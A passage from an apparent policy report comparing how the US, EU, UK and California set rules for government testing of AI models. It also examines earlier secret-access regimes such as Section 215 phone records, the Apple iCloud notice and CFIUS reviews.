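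Congress could meet all four parts, and it came closer when a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the export control order. For the framework, the first useful step in January would be for a committee chair to ask Cairncross for the seven pages and the date, if any, when they were classified.

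## Whether passing a law ensures public debate

If a committee obtained the voluntary framework and disliked it, Congress could try to replace it with a statute. People who favour a statute usually assume it would also lead to public debate, and it often does, because a published bill gives outsiders a text to object to. But legislators can also agree on a rule in private, attach it to a much larger bill and vote within days. Much of American law on AI was made in roughly this way.

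### How a rider becomes law

A rider is a measure that legislators attach to a bill on another subject. It is most likely to pass on a must-pass bill, one that legislators feel bound to enact. AI riders usually go on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. According to Lawfare, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through this bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions.

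The armed services committees of the House and Senate each write a version of the defense bill. In June 2026 the House committee considered about 70 amendments in a 14-hour session, while the Senate committee planned to work behind closed doors, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A few senior members then reconcile the two versions. They can drop clauses, or add measures that neither committee wrote if party leaders and the chairs of other affected committees agree. Each chamber normally votes once on the final bill and cannot amend it. A member who objects to a clause on AI can then reject it only by voting against the whole bill, including the soldiers' pay rise.

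The last stage of passing a law can be very quick. Negotiators released the compromise text of the 2026 act on Sunday, December 7, 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The House passed it three days later, the Senate passed it on December 17, and Trump signed it the next day. The act is 1,259 pages long, according to Lawfare.

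A rider may contain proposals that are already public. In December 2026 negotiators agreed to add three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Members had introduced all three separately months before, so anyone could read the earlier versions. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last approval came in private from one senator, Banking Committee chair Tim Scott. Negotiators had also softened one of the bills, replacing a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML get permission. As of December 4 they had not released the final wording. A year earlier, negotiators had removed a different chip measure after a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House backed.

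Part of a law can stay secret after Congress passes it. Congress usually attaches the yearly intelligence authorisation to the defence bill, and the authorisation comes with a classified schedule of spending. This schedule "has the legal status of public law", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The president and the appropriations committees receive the schedule, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules, but the public knows only that it exists and cannot see the amounts.

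Congress could in principle use a similar technique for the voluntary framework. A one-sentence rider could declare that the terms officials wrote under the June 2026 order have the force of law, without reproducing them. Legislators would then be voting openly for seven pages of terms that the public had never read. No one has proposed this, but it would satisfy a critic who asked only for an act of Congress.

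Statutes can also leave the important choices to officials. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to write a framework for assessing the AI models it uses, but sets no performance standard that a model must meet. The framework is not due until June 2027, a year and a half after the vote. Another section ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of whether it had, and the act does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone that the committee exists. The first compulsory report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

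### The attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans could try to pass the ban without Democratic votes. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known about the two-page ban and would have voted no if she had. If she alone had switched, the bill would have failed 214 to 215, although party leaders might then have found another vote. Every member's position on the bill was on record, but in at least Greene's case, the public could not tell from the vote what she thought of the ban.

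The Senate handled the measure more openly, partly because its rules exclude provisions from a budget bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Supporters therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. By then governors, state legislators and child-safety groups were campaigning against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with Senator Ted Cruz, the main sponsor, then abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, Broadband Breakfast reports.

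Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it. Once the deal had collapsed, the ban's supporters had little reason to vote on the losing side, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the vote was possible only because senators may offer almost any number of amendments to a budget bill before they pass it. Members seldom get to amend the final text of a defence bill.

Next, in November 2025, Republican leaders discussed using the defence bill to override state AI laws, and Trump urged them to do it. State attorneys general from both parties objected, although no text had been agreed. Leaders gave up in early December, before the compromise bill came out. The measure was kept out in private negotiations, which can also add riders, and neither chamber voted on it.

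Trump then turned to an executive order, which needed no vote. After the text appeared without the measure, he wrote that he would issue the order that week, according to a news story reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). The order of December 11 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Over the next year, the main attempts to override state laws came from that order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

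Unlike the riders, the agency statement gave the public a chance to comment. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on its theory that federal law already displaces some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such power. A rider would have settled the matter with far greater legal force, without giving anyone a right to comment.

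Opponents defeated the rider both times in 2025, which is evidence that Congress can debate a rider properly. But they won because enough people noticed it in time. The proposal was simple and affected every state, and governors and attorneys general were ready to defend their own powers. A clause on how long the NSA may keep an unreleased model would probably get less attention, because it would affect perhaps a dozen companies, and most of the people who understood it would work for those companies or the government.

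### The 2027 defence and intelligence bills

Section 704 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 is the provision closest to pre-release access. It would expand the work of the AI Security Center, a part of the NSA that Congress wrote into law through the 2025 defence act. The center would run a test-bed, a secure computing environment where academic and company researchers could study AI security and test companies' models before release, with the companies' consent.

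The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would keep test results fairly open. The NSA director would write the terms of use, but could limit what researchers publish only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. The director would also give companies voluntary advice based on the tests, and other federal agencies could pay to use the test-bed. The bill does not require the NSA to publish the terms of use, so outsiders might read a finding without knowing what the company had agreed to.

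The text also contains an apparent mistake. It requires the director to rely as far as possible on computing resources provided under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was no longer in force. The drafters may have reused older language. Public drafts let outsiders catch such errors before a bill passes.

Under Section 701, the NSA would share intelligence about foreign threats for three years with AI developers that supply the military or the intelligence agencies. It could not choose participants in a way that gave one company a competitive advantage, or exclude a company for its political views. Critics want both protections, among others, for trusted partners under the voluntary framework. But anything companies told the government under the programme would be exempt from FOIA, and officials could not choose to release it.

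The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill by a bipartisan 14–3 vote in May 2026, before Trump signed the June order. The committee said the testing would help American companies keep foreign hackers and weapons programmes from misusing their models (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). It filed its report on August 5, just after officials finished the voluntary framework. The report summarises the test-bed in one sentence and does not explain how it would fit with the NSA's existing reviews.

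The House Intelligence Committee debated its own version in a closed session on July 20, as it usually does, and then released an unclassified text. The bill would write an expanded role for the AI Security Center into law, according to a Republican summary reported by CyberScoop. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) also said it was "significantly increasing funding" for the agencies' access to frontier models. The unclassified text gives no further details of the funding, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), so the public doesn't know how much the agencies would spend or whether any of it would pay for early access.

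The House defence bill is mostly about the Pentagon's own systems. It would create a programme for reporting faults and security incidents in AI that the department develops, buys or uses. The House passed it by 219 votes to 206 on July 22 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill in a 50–46 vote. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a text that only a Senate committee had approved. At that point, most senators had not had a chance to vote on any amendment.

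Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed one of the amendments awaiting that debate. It would have exempted AI companies from antitrust law when they coordinate to reduce serious AI risks, including by limiting a model's development or release. Without an exemption, competitors that jointly hold back a product risk breaking that law. The companies would first have to notify the attorney general, describing the risk and the planned restriction. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) exempts those notices from FOIA and bars officials from releasing them.

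Such a notice might describe an unfixed danger, which is a good reason to keep it private for a time, but the amendment sets no date for publishing even a summary. Three companies could lawfully agree to withhold a model for a year, and customers would have no reason to suspect it, so a publicly printed law would have created a deep secret. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but by early December it was unclear whether the final package would include one.

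None of the published provisions would require a developer to hand an unreleased model to officials. Congress had not enacted the 2027 defence or intelligence bill by December 4, so every provision could still change.

### The European Union: public votes and closed talks

The EU has gone further than the United States in giving officials a legal right to examine models. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission's AI Office does this work.

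Under the EU's AI Act, a company may have to open its model through a programming interface or provide source code. The European Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for a request, set a deadline and mention the possible fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They give the AI Office a stronger right to examine models than American officials have, but the act does not require companies to submit every powerful model for testing before release, so the office does not routinely get access 30 days ahead.

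Legislators settled these powers mostly in private. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, so comments on it that year could not have addressed Article 92. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Parliament added duties for such models to its position in June 2023. Parliament, the member governments and the Commission then negotiated the final text in closed three-way meetings called trilogues.

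The talks nearly failed after France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in November 2023 and proposed codes of conduct instead. European developers, including the French company Mistral, had lobbied against strict rules. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after a session spread over three days. The public first saw the full text in January 2024, when a journalist leaked it. Parliament approved the act on March 13 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

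As with an American rider, members of Parliament were voting on a deal that few of them had helped to make. But they had weeks to read it, and the whole bill was about AI. The EU's General Court had ruled in 2018 that Parliament could not have a general rule of refusing requests for trilogue documents. That ruling helps historians and persistent campaigners more than people trying to influence an upcoming meeting.

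#### The code of practice

The act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people took part, from companies, universities, civil society and other bodies. They saw drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final code came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

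Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that large developers had privileged access to the process. The companies attended separate workshops with the drafters, while many other participants were limited to short written comments and large online meetings. Several members of Parliament also protested when the third draft required companies only to consider some risks, including large-scale discrimination, instead of assessing them.

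That change is consistent with company influence but does not prove it, because some experts also wanted the code to focus on catastrophic risks. The developers had a good claim to extra meetings, since they would have to carry out the measures and knew what was technically possible. They also did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because the drafts were public, critics could at least point to the sentence that had changed and ask the drafters why. Nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed can do that with the American framework.

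#### The Digital Omnibus

Parliament and the member governments can legislate much faster when they face a deadline. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended it, took just over eight months, from November 19, 2025 to July 27, 2026. The Omnibus postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, some of which would otherwise have started on August 2. If legislators had missed that date, companies would have faced duties that the EU was about to delay, so legislators almost had to pass the bill.

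The Commission invited evidence for about four weeks before publishing its proposal, and did not carry out a full impact assessment. Legislators also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI apps that create fake nude images of people. The ban had wide support and a lot of press coverage, so it is a fairly benign example of a late addition. It still shows that legislators add other measures to urgent bills in Brussels, as they do in Washington.

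### The United Kingdom: access without a law

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government created in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. No statute gives it the power to demand access to one. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in a non-binding statement to work with governments on testing models before and after release.

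The government has since published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these short, broad documents, the parties promise to cooperate on research and security but take on no legal obligations. The memorandums do not specify how many days the institute gets for a test, whether the company removes the safeguards, or who decides what to publish, so the British public knows little more about these terms than the American public does.

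The institute has been more open about its work than about its agreements. In 2024 it published a description of how it chooses and runs evaluations, but kept detailed methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. This approach is close to what the American coalition requested in September 2026. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In December 2025 it reported trends across more than 30 models, mostly without naming them.

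Parliament has had to supervise the access arrangement without having voted on it. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned by reports that some developers had not given the AI Safety Institute access to models before release, and asked the government to name any that had refused. A committee can ask for names without a statute, but when companies are free to refuse access, ministers have a reason to protect the relationship by not embarrassing them publicly.

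### California: an open debate about confidential reports

California held the most open debate of any of these places. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He appointed a group of experts, who published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and issued a final version in June. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, used their work in a narrower bill, SB 53.

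Even this bill changed after its first vote. When the Senate initially passed SB 53 that spring, it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties in July. Assembly committees then debated them at public hearings, and lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits in the final weeks. The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 in September, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

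California's constitution generally requires legislators to publish the final text of a bill at least 72 hours before they vote. The House had at least that long for the 2026 defence act, but SB 53 was a few pages about one subject, and companies, unions and safety groups had been arguing over its main provisions for two months.

The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and all of them must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

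California does not make the most sensitive material public. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The state exempts both kinds of report from its public records law. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

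The state may therefore never tell residents whether a particular company's model escaped its controls. But legislators wrote that secrecy into a public text, after hearings where opponents could object. This process comes much closer than the American framework to Dennis Thompson's idea that citizens should be able to debate what officials withhold. California also asks for less than the American framework does, because SB 53 gives officials reports about models but no right to test them.

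### Comparing the eight rules

| Rule | Route | Public drafts | Comment period | Recorded vote | Binding force | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework, 2026 | Executive order, then officials and companies | None of the framework | None | None | None on paper | None required |
| Ban on US state AI laws, 2025 | Rider on the budget bill | Yes | None | House passed the whole bill 215–214; Senate removed the ban 99–1 | Failed; would have bound states | Does not apply |
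| NSA test-bed, 2027 intelligence bill | Annual authorisation | Committee text | None | 14–3 in committee | Not yet law; companies must consent | Researchers could publish, with limits |
| EU AI Act evaluation powers, 2024 | Statute, after closed talks | Yes, but the first had no such powers | On the first proposal only | 523–46 in Parliament | Binding, with fines | No general duty |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Experts appointed by the Commission | Three | Yes, for participants | None by legislators | Voluntary, but helps prove compliance | Some company summaries |
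| EU Digital Omnibus, 2026 | Fast statute | Yes | About four weeks, before the proposal | Yes | Binding | Does not apply |
| UK testing agreements, since 2023 | Agreement with each company | None | None | None | None | Some reports, not all naming models |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Statute | Yes | Public hearings | 29–8 in the Senate | Binding, with penalties | Company reports; anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |

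Legislation has one clear advantage for public debate. Outsiders could read every bill that reached a final vote beforehand, while the voluntary framework was still secret four months after officials finished it. Opponents were able to find two pages in a budget bill and defeat them because they could read the text.

A recorded vote is weaker evidence of debate than a public draft that people can comment on. The House voted on the ban on state AI laws only as part of a larger bill, and the European Parliament approved evaluation powers that negotiators had settled elsewhere. Legislators did not vote on the EU code, but it went through three public drafts and drew detailed criticism of particular clauses. Someone who wants a say in a rule on access would probably get more from a month with a draft than from a recorded vote three days after the text appears.

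How a rule is adopted is also a poor guide to what officials will publish later. Britain has released findings on named models without a statute, whereas California's statute guarantees that some reports stay confidential. A legislator who wants both debate and published results has to provide for each separately, for example by giving the access rule its own bill, leaving several weeks between the final text and the vote, and writing a duty to report into the law.

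Eight rules are too few to show that one route causes more openness than another. They do different things and come from places with different courts, parties and ways of governing, and two of them have not become law. No statute in the table requires developers to let officials examine every covered model before release, so the comparison cannot show how openly a legislature would debate such a requirement. The comparison also leaves out any arrangement that governments and companies have kept entirely secret, which probably makes private agreements look more open than they are.

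## What secrecy did in earlier rules on government access

Governments have hidden parts of their rules for examining private systems and businesses before, and enough has come out about some of them to judge the effects of secrecy. Those effects depend largely on what officials hid. Officials may publish a rule but keep each use of it confidential, as a tax office publishes the tax code but keeps tax returns private. Outsiders then can't check a particular decision, but they know what officials are allowed to do and can object to the rule. When the rule itself is secret, outsiders don't know what it allows and can't object to it. A public statute comes close to being a secret rule when officials and judges conceal how they interpret it.

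### Telephone records: a public law with a secret meaning

Congress passed the Patriot Act a few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask a court to order a business to hand over records relevant to an investigation. These requests went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at that time normally heard only the government's side. Anyone could read section 215, but few readers would have guessed that it allowed the NSA to collect the records of nearly every call that certain American telephone companies handled.

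Much of the public account comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch. Its chairman, David Medine, told a House committee that the NSA began collecting the phone records in late 2001 on the president's authority alone (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). The surveillance court approved the collection under section 215 in May 2006, then renewed its approval about every 90 days. The records showed the numbers on each call, the time and the duration, but not what people said.

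The court's orders did limit how the NSA could search the records. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a telephone number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then look up everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone one step further out. If each number had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, a single search would reach more than a million numbers. Real contacts overlap a lot, but a search could still include many people with no connection to terrorism.

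The court and the intelligence and judiciary committees in Congress oversaw the programme. The committees received briefings, and the administration wrote a classified summary for other members before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011. But in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the summary on to the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, warned in a debate that May that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was.

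This private oversight caught some mistakes. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new call records with a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. The practice dated back to 2006. A judge then required the agency to get the court's approval for searches, a restriction that lasted several months. According to Medine, the oversight board found no significant intentional misuse in any of the programme's breaches and attributed them to the programme's size and technical complexity.

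The overseers were much less effective at questioning whether section 215 allowed the programme at all. The surveillance court had issued detailed orders for seven years before one of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why bulk collection was legal. That opinion is dated August 29, 2013, twelve weeks after The Guardian used documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, to reveal the programme.

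Once outsiders could read the court's reasoning, they criticised it heavily. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its first full public study of the programme, *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215*. The board gave four reasons why section 215 did not authorise the programme. First, the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. Second, records of almost every call in the country could not all be "relevant" to an investigation unless the word lost its meaning. Third, the statute covered records that a company already held, but the orders required companies to supply new ones every day. Fourth, section 215 allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

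The board also found the programme of little use. It could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, according to a passage quoted by Digital Trends. IAPP's *PCLOB NSA phone program is illegal* reports that two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, voted against the recommendation to end bulk collection. The White House also rejected the board's legal analysis, according to Dice's *White House Rejects Agency's Slam of NSA Snooping* (2014). A year later, the government still had not carried out the recommendation, Common Dreams (2015) noted.

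In May 2015, three federal appeals court judges unanimously ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued within a week of the leak. It was a customer of the company named in the published order, so it had the proof of injury that the challengers in the Supreme Court's 2013 surveillance case had lacked. The ruling came nine years after the surveillance court's first order, but less than two years after the leak.

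In Bovens's terms, the failure was mostly one of explanation. The surveillance court received a lot of information and could impose consequences, as it did in 2009. But no opposing lawyer argued before it that the government had misread the statute, and the judges did not have to defend their reading to anyone outside the court. Some of them may have agreed with the government. A public argument might not have changed their minds, but it would have let a higher court hear the opposing case years earlier.

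Congress responded in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection that November. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government could request only those within two steps of a specific search term. The law also requires officials to consider for release every surveillance court decision that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable or at least a summary. The court can appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government or advise on technical points, and officials publish yearly figures on how often they use their powers. These changes made the rules for surveillance more public, but details of individual cases, such as the names of people under surveillance, remain secret.

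The yearly figures soon showed an increase that outsiders could question. The NSA received about 534 million call records in 2017 under orders covering 40 targets, up from 151 million the year before. In June 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting every call record it had obtained under the new system since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive. It said its analysts had noticed the problem only months earlier. The new rules hadn't prevented the error, but this time the public learned of it from the agency rather than from a leak.

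### Apple and the British notice

In Britain, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary order a company to keep a technical means of helping the authorities with surveillance. The order is called a technical capability notice, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, has to approve it first. Even with a notice in place, police and intelligence agencies still need warrants to get a particular person's data, as Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* explains.

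The Act is public, but a company that receives a notice may not disclose it without the home secretary's permission. On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice in January about encrypted data in iCloud, its online storage service. Later that month Apple stopped offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups so that even Apple can't read them. The Record pointed out that if the notice was the reason, the law forbade Apple to tell its customers.

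Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the judges to leave the hearing off the public list so that even its existence would be secret. They refused, calling a completely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step" in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). They published the date, the case number and their own names, but not the parties' names, and held the hearing in private on March 14. The BBC, nine other media organisations, campaign groups and five members of the US Congress sent arguments for openness.

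On April 7 the tribunal ruled that the public could know who was suing whom and what the case was about. The judges rejected the home secretary's assessment of the danger, which they had to accept unless it was irrational or had some other legal flaw. Their full reasons are in a private judgment, so outsiders don't know exactly why they rejected it.

The tribunal later decided to hear part of the case on "assumed facts", treating it as true that Apple had received a particular kind of notice without confirming that it had. Computer Weekly reported that an August 2025 ruling described the assumed notice as covering all iCloud users worldwide, not only those who had chosen the strongest encryption. Judges could use the same technique in a dispute about AI models. They could keep the owner's name secret while ruling on, for example, how long officials may hold an unreleased model. American federal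 courts would still need an injured plaintiff, though they can withhold its name when there is good reason.

By then the notice had become a diplomatic problem. On August 19, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The new order applied only to British users, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. According to the latest ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

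That ruling, on November 19, 2026, officially confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The home secretary had argued that confirmation would damage national security, but the judges did not believe her evidence that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice. Crane (2026) reports in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* that the judges inferred that the government had authorised briefings to The Times and the Financial Times, and noted that it had also let Apple brief senior American officials. Apple had told Congress that this permission covered the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff but expressly excluded legislators, so the government had used secrecy to choose who was told as well as to protect a capability.

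The judges agreed that publishing all the material would damage national security, and will decide later which details of the notice can be made public. They expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the first notice. Nobody can yet say whether the home secretary broke the law, so the delay has held up an answer but not the correction of any proven error.

Parliament had published the rule, so the Home Office could fairly say that it had kept only a case secret, but applying a rule to a new kind of case can involve interpreting it in a new way. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple's first two arguments concern whether the power covers interception outside Britain and whether officials can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The tribunal can hear both arguments entirely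 in public. They raise general questions about what Parliament allowed, and without the leak, only the government, the judicial commissioner and Apple might have known that these questions had come up.

### Foreign investment: public rules and confidential cases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines whether foreign purchases of American businesses endanger national security. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and offices are permanent members. The government publishes detailed rules for the committee's reviews but keeps almost every case confidential.

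The committee also started much as the AI framework did. President Gerald Ford created it by executive order in 1975. Congress gave the president power to block deals in 1988, but did not write the committee itself into law until 2007, after a dispute over its approval of a takeover that put a Dubai state-owned company in charge of operations at several American ports. Many legislators first heard about the approval from the press in early 2006. The company gave up the port operations within weeks of the outcry. Whether the approval was a mistake is debatable, but the dispute persuaded Congress to demand more regular reports.

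Today a company can read the timetable before it files. The committee has 30 days to assess a short declaration. A full notice gets a 45-day review, then an investigation of up to 45 days if the committee needs more time, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. If the case goes to the president, the president has 15 more days to decide and must make the decision public. The full process can therefore take up to 120 days, or much longer if a company withdraws and refiles, which restarts the timetable. Gaps in government funding also paused the deadlines on some cases filed in 2025 for more than 120 days in total, according to CFIUS's annual report.

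The law requires the committee to keep confidential what companies tell it, including the fact that they filed. Congress receives a classified annual report, and the public gets an anonymised version, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains. If the committee recommends that the president block a deal, it must say so in the classified report and offer Congress a briefing.

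| What CFIUS reported for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations and notices reviewed, including refiled deals | 347 |
| Full notices among them | 207 |
| Notices that led to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn notices that companies refiled | 51 |
| Deals abandoned after the committee raised security concerns | 7 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |

The committee cleared 67% of distinct deals at the first stage, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*. Investors can use such figures to estimate how long a review will take and how likely a deal is to fail it. Legislators can see whether the committee is meeting its deadlines.

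Outsiders can learn much less from the figures about whether the committee decides well. Over ten years companies filed 2,263 notices, and presidents formally decided only nine cases. Officials settled nearly all the rest in private, by clearing the deal, negotiating conditions or letting the company withdraw. Outsiders know that companies abandoned seven deals over security concerns in 2025, but can't check whether officials had good reasons or treated similar buyers alike. The published criteria don't help much, because they also let the president or the committee consider any other factors they think appropriate.

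Two disputes became public because presidents had to announce their decisions. In September 2012, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The statute bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a deal. But in July 2014 an appeals court ruled that officials had violated the company's right to a fair process by not showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it reply. The committee has been able to keep working under this requirement, and De Mooy proposes something similar for AI developers.

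The other dispute was about the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked it in January 2025, and the companies sued, alleging that politics rather than security had decided the matter. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase that June, subject to a security agreement. The agreement may explain some of the change, but a reversal within six months suggests that politics can strongly influence an individual case even when the rules and deadlines are public.

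CFIUS also publishes what happens to companies that don't file, but officials have published no equivalent for companies that stay out of the AI framework. Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. A company whose deal the committee clears is normally safe from another review, but one that doesn't file remains at risk because, as HSF Kramer notes, the committee's power to review the deal never expires. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of possible deals that companies had not reported, investigated 90 of them, opened 62 official inquiries and requested nine filings. A company can consider these figures when deciding whether to file.

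### What disclosure cost

Disclosure can do harm, and the Snowden leak is the strongest example in these cases. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that the leak had done tremendous damage to national security, and that most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said that year that the leak had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. The encryption made surveillance harder, but it also protected ordinary users from criminals. The fullest damage assessments are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the harm officials have shown and how much they only expected.

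Most of these claims concern Snowden's whole collection of documents, much of it about spying abroad. There is far less public evidence that revealing the court's reading of section 215 did harm. The government kept the telephone programme running for more than two years after the leak, which it would hardly have done if publicity had made it useless. Disclosure may have led some suspects to avoid telephones, but on the board's findings, any resulting loss to the country would have been small. Brand argued in her dissent that the programme could be worth having even if it had not yet stopped an attack, and if she was right, the loss could have been larger.

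Keeping the legal reading secret may also have made the eventual damage worse. Officials could have published the court's reasoning in 2006 and withheld the names of companies and targets. Instead, the reading came out along with a huge number of documents they had better reasons to protect. Snowden might have taken those documents anyway, so it would be unfair to blame all the damage on the secret reading of section 215. But when a rule is likely to become public only through a leak, officials can't control what else comes out with it.

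The harm from disclosure in the Apple case is harder to judge, because the Home Office gave its main evidence in private. But by the September 2026 hearing, the facts it had once called dangerous had been public for 17 months, and it produced no assessment that their release had done any damage, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that the original warning was exaggerated. Disclosing the contents of the notice could still do harm, since knowing exactly which data the authorities can reach might help a criminal avoid them.

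CFIUS has published its procedure for years, just as officials published the key lengths that triggered encryption export reviews. A hostile buyer can use the procedure, for instance to structure a small investment so that it falls outside the committee's powers. The committee accepts that risk and withholds more sensitive material. Its latest public report omits even a summary of what intelligence agencies concluded about coordinated foreign attempts to buy American technology companies.

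### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Unlike CFIUS, the AI framework keeps its rules secret as well as its cases. The June 2026 order is public, as section 215 was, but it leaves much to interpretation. For example, it allows requirements on the government's "use" of a model without defining the word. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have chosen a cautious meaning or one that most readers of the order would not expect.

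| Arrangement | What was hidden | Who outside the agencies could check it | How problems became public | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone records | The legal reading and the orders | A secret court and some legislators | A leak | 7 years from the first court order |
| Apple notice | The notice and its scope | A judicial commissioner, then a tribunal | A leak, then Apple's lawsuit | Weeks to press reports; about 22 months to official confirmation |
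| CFIUS | Individual cases | Congress; courts on fair process | Press reports and company lawsuits | Weeks for the ports deal; almost 22 months to a ruling for Ralls |
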